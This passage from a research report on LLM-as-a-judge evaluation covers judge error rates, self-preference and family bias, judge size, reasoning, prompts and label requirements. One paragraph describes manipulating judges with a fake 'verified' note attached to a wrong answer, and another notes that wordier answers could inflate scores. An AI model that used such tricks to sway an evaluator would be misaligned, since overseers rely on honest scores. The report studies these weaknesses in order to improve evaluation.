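One reason is that a judge can have the same J for two models but different error rates. A sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 give the same J as 0.7 and 0.9, but they turn a true score of 0.60 into judged scores of 0.66 and 0.46. Something similar happened in engineering, where Mistral Large's specificity was clearly lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, by 16 points, but its sensitivity was 5.5 points higher. These differences partly offset each other in J, and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet shared calibration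 still gave a gap of +20.8 points. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed the problem.

These checks require labels for every model, so they cancel much of the reduction in labels from shared calibration. Comparing ten models takes 200 labels if the models share them and 2,000 if each needs its own 200. In the biology study, shared calibration used 239 labels. With the same total, PPI++ had about 120 labels for each model, and its interval with Mistral Large was 18 points wide. Doubling the labels narrowed the interval to about 10 points.

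Detecting a small gap between two models takes far more labels than detecting a large one. Suppose the judge is the one from the running example, judged answers are unlimited, and the labelled answers come from a different random sample of questions for each model. A 95% interval of ±3 points around the gap then takes about 1,260 labels per model, twice as many as the same interval around a single score. Labelling both models' answers to the same questions would reduce that number.

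### Why a judge treats models differently

#### Preference for its own answers

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers. A judge that prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased, since they may be better. *Play Favorites* (2025) therefore fits a regression that predicts a judge's score from the human score for the same answer. Any extra credit the judge gives to its own answers, or to those of its model family, appears as a separate term.

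*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how often a judge passed answers that had failed criteria a program can check. It divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio above one means that the judge's specificity is lower for its own answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B.

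GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it rarely passed other models' failures. It can't have passed more than 5% of them, or it would have passed more than 100% of its own. Strong models also tend to fail on problems that are harder to judge. In three of four groups of similarly difficult problems, the ratio was still between 7 and 15, but it was zero in the easiest group.

On HealthBench, where the criteria are medical and often subjective, GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points and Gemma 3 4B raised its own by 10.9, not counting each judge's general leniency. These figures compare each judge with a majority vote of five models, so they don't show how far the scores were from human ones.

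Other studies find that the direction of self-preference varies between judges. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose between answers that two other models had rated as almost equal. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it chose a comparable answer from another model. The difference ranged from +31 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models clearly favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models'. By contrast, all eleven models in *Composition, Not Conversation* favoured their own answers, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 for the weakest model.

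*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task with no correct answer to separate self-preference from differences in writing style and quality. When the judges didn't know the source, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding the source is therefore sensible, but it does not remove the effects of style and shared mistakes.

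#### Preference for related models

Excluding a judge from the ranking doesn't stop it from favoring its own family if other models from that family remain. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from the same four families on 194 prompts. No judge judged its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available wins, 7.6 points more than the 54.4% the other three judges gave them. Across the four families, this difference averaged 6.7 points, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

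The result depends on comparing how different judges score the same family's answers. In the Qwen judge's verdicts alone, Qwen's lead over the other families suggests a bias of 16 points, but much of that lead is due to better answers. By the same measure, Yi's judge appears unbiased because Yi's answers were the weakest. When Awuni and colleagues used human verdicts to control for answer quality, the family effect hardly changed.

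Familiar wording seems to explain part of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. On average, a judge assigned about twice the probability to each token of its own family's answers as to other families'. Adding this token probability to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect. A lift of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that uses a model judge.

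Family preference isn't universal either. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 underrated Gemma 3 by 10 points.

#### Shared mistakes

Models from different companies can also make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even after accounting for whether they shared a developer.

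A judge that grades by its own answers accepts the mistakes it shares with a model. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. If a judge's error rates were the same for every model, they would produce a similar pattern without changing the models' ranking. But judges also gave extra credit to some models from their own company, which can change the ranking. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge separately for each model it grades.

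In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured similarity as how much two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Nine judges graded free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions from a large set of models, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%.

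#### Answer length

Judges often prefer longer answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare four models' summaries of 200 news articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. After the models rewrote their summaries to a fixed length, the slightly longer one won only 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, because a longer summary can contain more useful information. The study had no human verdicts to test this.

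*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by having judges compare each answer with a padded version of it. On a scale where zero means no preference, results ranged from +0.44 for a Llama judge to −0.12 for a Claude judge, which slightly preferred the shorter version. The same judges nearly always preferred a complete answer to a truncated one.

A judge's preference for longer answers distorts a comparison only if the models' answers differ in length. In *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of spoken answers, every judge favoured longer answers, but this mostly affected close contests and didn't benefit particular models. The judges' rankings still correlated above 0.9 with the reference ranking.

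#### Different paths through a task

A judge that grades an AI agent's work may have to read the whole record of a long series of actions, called a *trajectory*. Even if the judge grades trajectories the same way for every agent, its error rates can differ between agents because their trajectories differ.

Suppose that a judge recognises 90% of successes with short trajectories and 50% of those with long ones, and has a specificity of 0.7 for both lengths. Agent A succeeds on 60% of tasks, and 80% of its successes are short. Agent B succeeds on 65%, but only 20% of its successes are short. The judge's sensitivity is then 0.82 for A and 0.58 for B, and their judged scores are 0.61 and 0.48. B scores 13 points lower than A, even though its true success rate is 5 points higher.

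Real judges may show even larger differences. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges' sensitivity fell from 0.84–0.88 on the shortest third of trajectories to 0.18–0.48 on the longest third. They didn't rerun it, and the analysis doesn't show that length itself caused the drop.

In a simulated benchmark with four agents, applying the same correction to every agent gave scores that were off by up to 24.5 points, even with the judge's exact average error rates. The corrected scores never put all four agents in the right order in 250 runs. Having people check a random sample of each agent's trajectories kept the bias below 0.3 points, and the resulting intervals contained the true score about 94% to 95% of the time.

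Estimating error rates separately for each type of trajectory can also work, but it needs many labels. When trajectories were divided into 48 types by length, kind of task and tool use, 600 labels gave enough data for types that made up only 21% of the new trajectories. Even with 4,800 labels, the average error was 7.7 points, compared with about 2 points when people checked a random 12% of the trajectories being scored.

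Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a range of possible ranks for each agent. If two of eight agents are clearly better than a given agent and three are clearly worse, its rank is from third to fifth. The tests used to decide whether one agent is clearly better than another have to allow for the number of comparisons and for related tasks. In a simulation with eight equally good systems and ten tasks from each of 40 software projects, treating all 400 tasks as independent produced at least one false difference in 19% of runs. Grouping the tasks by project reduced this to 3.5%.

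## Are larger judges more accurate?

The simplest way to get a more accurate judge is to use a larger model. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values it learns in training. A "7B" model has seven billion. The fairest test of size compares judges from one model family, which a developer has trained in much the same way at several sizes. Comparisons across families also reflect differences in training. Within a family, larger judges usually agree with people more often, but the gains are uneven and differ greatly between tasks.

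### One family at six sizes

Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, gave six judges from the Qwen2.5 family the same prompt and measured each judge's human agreement and rank correlation. Human agreement is the share of 6,500 Chatbot Arena contests in which the judge matched the voter. Voters could also call a tie, so a judge that picked among the three outcomes at random would match the voter about a third of the time. Rank correlation compares the judge's ranking of 26 models with Chatbot Arena's, and is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

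Narayanan also ran the SummEval comparison with experts at six sizes of Qwen2.5, taking each rating directly from the model's probabilities without any written reasoning. The table averages the correlation over the four qualities, and its last column converts that average into a label multiplier, assuming unlimited judged answers:

| Parameters | Agreement with Arena voters (Salinas and colleagues) | Rank correlation with Arena (Salinas and colleagues) | Correlation with experts (Narayanan) | Label multiplier with experts |
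|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 36% | 0.09 | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| 1.5B | 37% | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.20 |
| 3B | 42% | 0.82 | 0.32 | 1.11 |
| 7B | 45% | 0.83 | 0.48 | 1.31 |
| 14B | not tested | not tested | 0.49 | 1.31 |
| 32B | 48% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.43 |
| 72B | 50% | 0.88 | not tested | not tested |

A judge 64 times as large makes 100 expert labels worth 143 instead of 102. The 1.5B judge already provides nearly half of that gain. The 3B judge did worse than the 1.5B one on three of the four qualities, which Narayanan attributes to sensitivity to the prompt. For comparison, a single expert's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with those of the other two. The judge's correlation with the crowdworkers' ratings, which barely agreed with the experts', stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 at every size, so at best the judge multiplied the effective number of crowdworker labels by about 1.003.

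### Why a weak judge can rank models well

The 3B judge matched voters on only 42% of contests, but its ranking of the models correlated at 0.82 with Arena's. The ranking is based on averages over many answers, which contain much less noise than single verdicts.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.6 each, so its J is only 0.2. It compares two models with a fixed opponent, against which their human win rates are 30% and 60%. Their judged win rates are 46% and 52%. With 250 answers from each model, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so the judge puts the models in the right order 91% of the time. If the human win rates were 30% and 35%, the judged gap would be one point and the judge would order them correctly only 59% of the time. A set of 26 models contains many large gaps, so a judge can get a high rank correlation while misordering models with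 similar win rates.

This also explains why more questions improved the rank correlation in the experiment but left human agreement unchanged. Agreement is a property of single verdicts, so adding contests only makes the estimate of it more precise. Agreement is also better for comparing judges. With 6,500 verdicts, its standard deviation was 0.6 points, small enough to separate the 32B judge from the 72B one. The rank correlations of those two judges varied by 0.05 to 0.07, so they were tied on that measure.

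A judge can achieve a high rank correlation without recognising good answers. Salinas and colleagues found that judges below 7B did no better, on either measure, than a rule that always prefers the longer answer. Such a rule ranks models fairly well if better models tend to write longer answers, but a developer could raise a model's score just by making it wordier.

Larger judges also separate systems more sharply. In Narayanan's series, which system wrote a summary explained 5.5% of the variation in the smallest judge's scores, 39.5% in the largest judge's and 26.5% in the experts'. Summary length accounts for little of this, since adjusting for it lowers the largest judge's figure only to 36.9%.

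### Newer families

The gains from size looked different in a larger test with newer models. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 judges choose between pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. They measured accuracy on 11,765 pairs for which a person, another AI or a benchmark's own criteria had named a winner. Seven of the judges belong to the Qwen3.5 family:

| Qwen3.5 judge | All pairs | Arena votes | Human choices between summaries | RewardBench 2 |
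|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 47.9% | 47.2% | 48.5% | 48.3% |
| 2B | 59.3% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 67.1% |
| 4B | 63.8% | 63.6% | 33.7% | 89.6% |
| 9B | 66.7% | 61.4% | 50.1% | 88.4% |
| 27B | 70.8% | 65.1% | 67.2% | 92.0% |
| 122B (10B active) | 69.0% | 61.3% | 65.1% | 93.7% |
| 397B (17B active) | 69.1% | 61.7% | 66.3% | 94.0% |

Overall accuracy rises up to 27B and then levels off. The two largest judges are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, so their total size overstates the computation they use for each verdict. The 397B judge uses 17B parameters per token and the 122B judge uses 10B. A line through the 9B and 27B results gives 69.1% for an ordinary 17B model, the same as the 397B judge's score, and 67.1% for a 10B model, two points below the 122B judge's score. Active parameters may therefore be a better guide to accuracy than total parameters,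 though two models are too few to be sure. The plateau could also be partly an artefact, because Cao and colleagues screened the pairs using the 27B model's verdicts, which may favour that model.

The 33.7% in the summaries column is hard to explain by poor judgement alone, because a judge that guesses should be right half the time. Judges could also declare a tie or give an unreadable answer, neither of which could match a label that named a winner. The summaries dataset accounts for about 40% of the extra correct verdicts between 4B and 27B, so some of the apparent gain from size may come from larger models giving a usable verdict more often.

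On Arena votes, Gemma 4 31B scored highest of the 21 judges, at 65.4%, and the 4B judge was within two points of it. The largest judge, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and scored 64.0%. If the votes are evenly split and a judge errs equally in both directions, the multiplier is 1.08 for the 4B judge and 1.10 for Gemma 4 31B.

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested three sizes of Kev, a family of *decision models*. These return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. The smallest was close to guessing when it had to choose between answers:

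| Test | Chance | Kev 0.8B | Kev 4B | Kev 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (correctness) | 50% | 54.0% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 50% | 48.4% | 71.8% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2 (best of four answers) | 25% | 32.7% | 57.3% | 58.0% |

The step from 4B to 9B adds at most three points on any of the tests. 

#### Is there a formula?

With an equation relating a judge's accuracy to its size, an evaluator could predict how much a larger judge would help before paying for it. Salinas and colleagues report measurements from their scaling experiments but don't fit an equation to them, although they describe their results as "scaling laws".

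A single equation relating size to accuracy would be hard to trust, given the series above. In Qwen2.5, agreement with Arena voters rose by about 5 points for a tenfold increase in size, from 7B to 72B. In Qwen3.5, accuracy on all pairs rose at a rate of about 8 points per tenfold increase between 4B and 27B. Extending that line to 397B predicts about 81% accuracy, 12 points higher than the actual figure. The two rates also come from different tasks, and a tie could be the right answer only in the Arena contests.

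### How much depends on training?

Size does not predict accuracy well across model families. In the JudgeProfile test, Gemma 4 31B judged 71.6% of pairs correctly, ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.7 trillion parameters) at 69.8% and Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) at 67.5%. Kimi K3 came first with 72.7%, only about one point ahead of Gemma 4 31B, though it is about 90 times the size. Gemma 4 31B also scored 4.4 points higher than the older Gemma 3 27B, which is nearly the same size and scored 67.2%. Tripling the size of a Qwen3.5 judge from 9B to 27B produced about the same gain.

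Subramanian's results show even larger differences between models of the same size. Three of the decision models, Clef, pplx-decider 1.2 and DReX-Max, have 27 billion parameters each. On LLMBar, Clef chose the right answer 64.0% of the time, while the other two scored 87.1% and 88.3%. Part of this gap came from the form of the question, since Clef reached 81.1% when it checked each answer separately against a list of criteria.

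An evaluator choosing between judges from different developers therefore learns little from their parameter counts and has to test them on labelled answers.

### Can longer reasoning replace size?

Reasoning before the verdict can help a small judge more than extra parameters do, at least when one answer is objectively correct. Subramanian ran the same 4B model, Qwen3.5-4B, with reasoning switched off and on, and compared it with much stronger models. The last column gives the rank correlation with human ratings of helpfulness from a dataset called HelpSteer2:

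| Judge | Reasoning | JudgeBench | LLMBar | MT-Bench human votes | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | off | 65.6% | 67.3% | 81.5% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-4B | on | 84.0% | 84.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | off | 70.1% | 74.2% | 82.6% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | off | 84.4% | 87.8% | 83.1% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 | on | 93.1% | 89.6% | not tested | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | on | 94.7% | 91.4% | not tested | 0.43 |

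On JudgeBench, the small model with reasoning matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning. By the same conversion as before, reasoning would raise the small model's multiplier on evenly split comparisons of this kind from 1.1 to 1.9. A strong judge also benefits, since reasoning raises GPT-5.6's multiplier from 1.9 to 3.9.

The small model took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for the Kev judge of the same size. It also reached its 4,000-token limit on 63% of the JudgeBench pairs and had to answer from unfinished reasoning, though it was still right on 83% of those. Subramanian tested it in only one presentation order, so the comparison with the other judges isn't exact.

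Larger judges were not clearly more accurate in the last two columns. On MT-Bench votes, the 4B model without reasoning was less than two points behind GPT-5.6, which is well within the sampling error for 313 pairs. On helpfulness, neither a stronger model nor more reasoning improved the correlation, which implies a multiplier of only about 1.2. Noise in the ratings can't fully explain this, because pplx-decider reached a correlation of 0.50, although its confidence interval overlaps those of the other judges. More reasoning helps a judge find a mistake in a proof, but it may not help it predict how much weight people give to detail or brevity.

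Cao and colleagues found evidence for that explanation. They also asked the judges which response had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, rigour and warmth. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the qualities they could both compare consistently. They disagreed about the winner partly because they gave the qualities different weights.

The test set-up can also matter more than any of this. On MT-Bench votes, Cao and colleagues measured 54.8% accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B, 27 points below Subramanian's figure for the same model without reasoning. In their test, the 2B judge (65.0%) beat the 397B judge (51.3%). Subramanian required the judge to name a winner and averaged its answers over both presentation orders, which removes ties and much of the position bias. The two samples of votes also differ, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes.

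A more capable judge may help most on long inputs. On pairs of responses to texts of about 4,000 tokens, Kev 4B chose correctly 78% of the time and GPT-5.6 without reasoning 83%. At about 8,000 tokens, Kev's accuracy fell to 59%, while GPT-5.6's was 85%. These are different kinds of model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. There were also only 59 pairs at each length.

### Can a better prompt replace size?

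A more detailed prompt makes small judges more accurate, sometimes by more than switching to a larger model would. Subramanian replaced the question "which answer is better?" with a checklist that the judge applied to each answer separately. The checklist had six general items, such as whether every factual claim was correct, and three to six that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote for each question. Kev 4B's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 81.1% on LLMBar, compared with 74.7% for Kev 9B choosing directly, and from 57.3% to 71.0% on RewardBench 2. On JudgeBench, where the judge has to find errors in difficult reasoning, its accuracy rose by less than two points, which could be chance. The checklist gave the five strongest decision models only one statistically significant gain, a 7-point rise in pplx-decider's accuracy on RM-Bench, where the worse answer is sometimes the more elaborate one.

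Cao and colleagues tried a *rubric*, a list of criteria in the prompt. For each dataset, they used labelled examples to find the six qualities that best predicted the preferred response, then named those qualities in the prompt:

| Judge | No rubric | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% |

With the rubric, the 4B judge was as accurate as the 9B judge without it, but the 9B judge with the rubric was still much less accurate than the 27B judge without it. The rubric improved the 27B judge's accuracy almost as much as the smallest judge's, so it added to the benefit of size instead of replacing it.

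Salinas and colleagues searched more widely, testing 4,480 judges that combined 80 prompts with seven models, four temperatures, and one or both presentation orders. To keep the cost near $2,000, they tested all the judges on a ninth of the contests, then the best third of the judges on a third of the contests, and finally the best ninth on the full set. They report that the winning judges, all based on models anyone can download, were more accurate than earlier judges. Their search varied the model along with the prompt, so the improvement isn't due to prompting alone.

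A reference answer from a stronger model closes more of the gap on questions with one right answer. GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer for each JudgeBench question, and Kev 4B only had to check whether an answer agreed with it. Kev's accuracy rose from 66.6% to 88.0%. In another of Subramanian's tests, judges had to pick a correct answer from 16 attempts at each question. With one reference per question, Kev succeeded 87% of the time, for half a cent per question. GPT-5.6 with reasoning graded all 16 answers itself and succeeded 91% of the time, for 8 cents per question. The saving would be larger on a benchmark, because every model answers the same questions and can be graded against the same references.

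Judging answers against a reference fails when there is no single answer to match. On the RewardBench 2 questions that test precise instruction following, Kev picked the best of four answers 50% of the time with a checklist and 28% with a reference, close to the 25% expected by chance.

### Sensitivity to order and wording

A weak judge's verdict often depends on which answer comes first. On JudgeBench, swapping the two answers changed 68% of Kev 0.8B's verdicts, 39% of Kev 4B's and 38% of Kev 9B's. It changed 29% of Haiku 5.5's verdicts and 10% of GPT-5.6's, or 1.4% when GPT-5.6 used reasoning.

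When swapping the order of the two answers changes the verdict, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% on those pairs. Position bias can therefore be separated from other mistakes. Kev 4B was right 63.3% of the time on a single query, and its verdict changed on 38.6% of pairs, so its accuracy on the remaining pairs was (0.633 − 0.386 × 0.5)/0.614 ≈ 72%. The same calculation gives 88% for GPT-5.6, so the smaller judge makes many more mistakes even when order doesn't affect its verdict.

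Querying a judge with the two answers in both orders and averaging the results cancels its position bias, but doubles the number of queries. Doing this raised Kev 4B's accuracy on JudgeBench from 61.1% to 66.6%, while GPT-5.6's stayed at 84.4%. A small judge therefore saves less money than its price per query suggests, because it benefits more from the second query than a large judge does.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, found a similar pattern with older models. They took 500 pairs of answers, showed the better answer first, then moved it to second place and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. The share was 8% to 10% for three judges with strong reasoning (DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 46% for Qwen3-8B. It was 25% for Kimi-K2-Instruct, which is much larger than Qwen3-8B but is not a reasoning model. This test detects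 only a preference for the first answer, but small judges can also prefer the second. When Cao and colleagues asked Qwen3.5's 0.8B and 2B models to compare responses on individual qualities, both picked the second response about 80% of the time.

Reasoning does not remove every bias. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote pairs of answers so that the worse one was longer, o4-mini reversed 30% of its correct verdicts and Kimi-K2-Instruct reversed 13%.

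Small judges can also be easy to manipulate. Subramanian added a note to the wrong answer claiming that someone had verified it. The note reversed 77% of Qwen3.5-4B's correct verdicts when it judged without reasoning, but only 2% of GPT-5.6's. In the Kev family, the share of reversed verdicts rose from 23% at 0.8B to 36% at 9B when the judge chose directly between answers, but fell from 42% to 16% when it used the checklist.

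A judge's decisions also vary with the wording of its instructions. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words. They also repeated each instruction unchanged to measure and subtract the judge's ordinary inconsistency. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and the loss on 1-to-5 ratings was about three times the next largest. Within a model family, parameter count didn't predict how stable a judge was.

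### When is a larger judge worth its price?

For a fixed budget and the best mix of labels and verdicts, the variance of the corrected score is proportional to

(√((1 − ρ²)c_h) + √(ρ²c_j))²,

where c_h is the price of a human label and c_j the price of a judged answer. This follows from the two-term variance formula and the best ratio of judged answers to labels.

Narayanan's correlations with experts are 0.48 for the 7B judge and 0.55 for the 32B judge. Suppose a label costs $1 and the 32B judge costs four times as much per answer as the 7B judge. If the 7B judge costs 0.1 cents per answer, it cuts the variance by 21% compared with spending the whole budget on labels, and the 32B judge cuts it by 24%. If the 7B judge costs 1 cent per answer, it cuts the variance by 15% and the 32B judge cuts it by 11%. The two judges reduce the variance equally when the 7B judge costs about 0.4 cents per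 answer.

Reasoning can justify a much bigger price increase on tasks with correct answers. Suppose turning it on raises the price of each Qwen3.5-4B verdict from 0.01 cents to 1 cent. At the accuracies measured on JudgeBench, the judge would cut the variance by 9% without reasoning and by 36% with it.

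## How much labelled data does it take to improve and to check a judge?

An evaluator can improve a judge by choosing a larger model, using a better prompt, or giving it human labels to learn from. The evaluator also needs labels to measure how often the judge is right and to correct the benchmark score. The same labels can serve both of these purposes, because both compare the judge's verdicts with labels it has never seen. Labels the judge has learned from can't be reused this way, because its verdicts on those answers no longer show how well it grades other answers.

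### How quickly do judges learn?

A few hundred labels can be enough when the judge has little to learn. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer nine questions about each of 250 simulated conversations with an assistant. They trained a small neural network to predict from those answers the satisfaction rating, from 1 to 4, that each of 24 annotators would give. They repeated the training on random fractions of the annotators' 741 ratings and tested the network on 223 conversations with real users. Performance was reasonably good with 20% of the ratings, or about 150, and levelled off between 80% and 100%.

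The labels helped much more when the judge supplied more information. The untrained judge's satisfaction ratings had a correlation of 0.14 with people's. Training the network on that one question raised the correlation to 0.21, and adding the other eight questions raised it to 0.35. The correlation was only 0.20 when the network did not also learn each annotator's habits.

Even a correlation of 0.35 corresponds to a label multiplier of just 1.14. The paper also reports a typical error of 0.42 points, about half the error from always guessing the average rating. That is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.35, at which the typical error could hardly fall below 0.75 points.

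Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, measured learning curves for judges that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query. They compared three ways of using the same labels. Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded passages with the labelled examples in its prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 used the examples to write short grading programs for each query, which then ran without a language model. Finally, a small classifier was fine-tuned for each query. The table shows agreement with trained assessors on one collection, measured by *Krippendorff's alpha* (α), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, like weighted kappa:

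| Labels per query | Sonnet 5.5 | Written programs | Fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.635 | 0.653 | – |
| 4 | – | 0.708 | 0.513 |
| 8 | – | 0.729 | – |
| 12 | – | 0.747 | – |
| 16 | 0.713 | 0.750 | 0.665 |
| 64 | 0.767 | 0.826 | – |

Across three collections, 16 labels raised the programs' α by 0.096 to 0.166, and more than half of the gain came from the first four labels. Sonnet gained less from 16 labels, between 0.035 and 0.078 on five collections of short passages, and another 48 labels added a similar amount. On two collections of longer documents, even 64 labels hardly changed Sonnet's agreement.

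The fine-tuned classifier needed more labels. With four per query, it agreed with the assessors less than Sonnet did with none. Agichtein and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar classifiers, trained on 64 to 256 labels per query, did better than the 16-label programs.

Each label helps the judge with only one query, so even sixteen labels per query come to about 2,270 across the 142 queries in the three collections. The experiment also used labelled passages spread evenly across the assessors' grades, which can be selected only after the assessors have graded them. Labelling the three passages that a keyword search ranked highest is practical, but it changed the programs' α by at most 0.031.

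An evaluator can also recalibrate the judge's output without changing the judge. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses 20 to 320 labels to fit a formula that converts a judge's probabilities for each rating into probabilities for the human rating. This improved accuracy and calibration on average across six judges. Putting labelled examples in the prompt did poorly by comparison.

Recalibration adds less precision to a corrected benchmark score, because PPI++ already rescales the judge's scores. Recalibration helps only if the judge gives ratings or probabilities that have a curved relationship with the human labels.

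Training on thousands of labels can make a small judge more accurate than a much stronger model. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) used 9,615 chatbot replies that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalization. They trained a *soft prompt*, a set of 32 numerical vectors placed before the judge's written instructions, and left the model itself unchanged. This improved agreement with the human ratings for all four models they tested, on all three qualities. Qwen3.5 9B then agreed with the ratings more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did, which had not been trained on the labels.

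Part of the improvement came because some starting points were very poor. With short instructions, Qwen3.5 9B had an α of −0.40 for toxicity, which is worse than chance. Replacing those instructions with the guidelines the annotators used raised α to 0.76 without any training. The guidelines had mixed effects on the other two qualities, but they take little effort to try before collecting thousands of labels.

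### Changes that don't make a judge more accurate

Labelled examples can also shift a judge's verdicts without making it better at telling good answers from bad. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama 3.1 8B compare answers about videos with reference answers. They gave the judge four graded examples and varied how many of them were acceptances. On 200 answers from one benchmark, a consensus of two annotators, with a model breaking ties, accepted 56.5%. The last three columns follow from the published error counts:

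| Examples in the prompt | Judge accepts | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58.0% | 73.5% | 62.1% | 0.36 |
| 2 and 2, first set | 55.5% | 62.8% | 54.0% | 0.17 |
| 2 and 2, second set | 55.0% | 68.1% | 62.1% | 0.30 |
| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86.0% | 93.8% | 24.1% | 0.18 |

When given mostly accepted examples, the judge accepted 86% of the same answers. On the full test set, this raised the benchmark accuracy 26.8 points above the average for the other three sets of examples. The increase on a second benchmark was 15.6 points. Giving the judge mostly rejected examples did not cause a comparable drop on either benchmark.

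Only one set of examples had more acceptances than rejections, and it also had a different mix of question types, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a test with a single example supports the direction of the effect, since scores were 5 points higher on one benchmark and 7 points higher on the other when that example was an acceptance.

Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing correct and incorrect answers in the examples and averaging over several sets. Balance matters because a random sample of a strong model's answers is skewed towards correct ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, four random examples will include at least three correct answers 95% of the time.

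But the balanced judges looked accurate only because their mistakes cancelled out. With the first balanced set, J was 0.17, about the same as with the skewed set. At those error rates, a model with a true score of 0.80 would get a judged score of 0.59.

Training a judge on an even mix of labels can also skew its grades. In one of Agichtein and colleagues' document collections, more than half of the labelled documents for a typical query were relevant, compared with 3.5% of those the judge had to grade. The fine-tuned classifier marked far too many documents as relevant, and its α was only 0.13.

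Rewriting the instructions without human labels can fail in a different way. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most often. On SummEval, the summaries dataset that Narayanan used, the judges then agreed more with one another (α rose by 0.069). Their agreement with the experts did not detectably change (rank correlation changed by −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021).

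To test whether the choice of parts mattered, Han and Kim also clarified an equal number of rubric parts chosen at random from outside the most disputed ones. This raised agreement between judges much less than clarifying the disputed parts did. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after clarifying the disputed parts than after clarifying the random ones, though none of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. A clearer rubric can lead judges to the same interpretation, but without human labels or guidance the editing model cannot check whether people share that interpretation.

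### How many labels does it take to measure a judge?

Sensitivity, specificity and the agreement rate are all proportions, so measuring one of them to within a distance d takes about 1.96²q(1 − q)/d² labels, where q is the proportion. For the judge in the running example:

| Quantity | Value | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 35 correct answers | 138 | 384 |
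| Specificity | 0.7 | 81 incorrect answers | 323 | 896 |
| Agreement rate | 0.82 | 57 answers of either kind | 227 | 630 |

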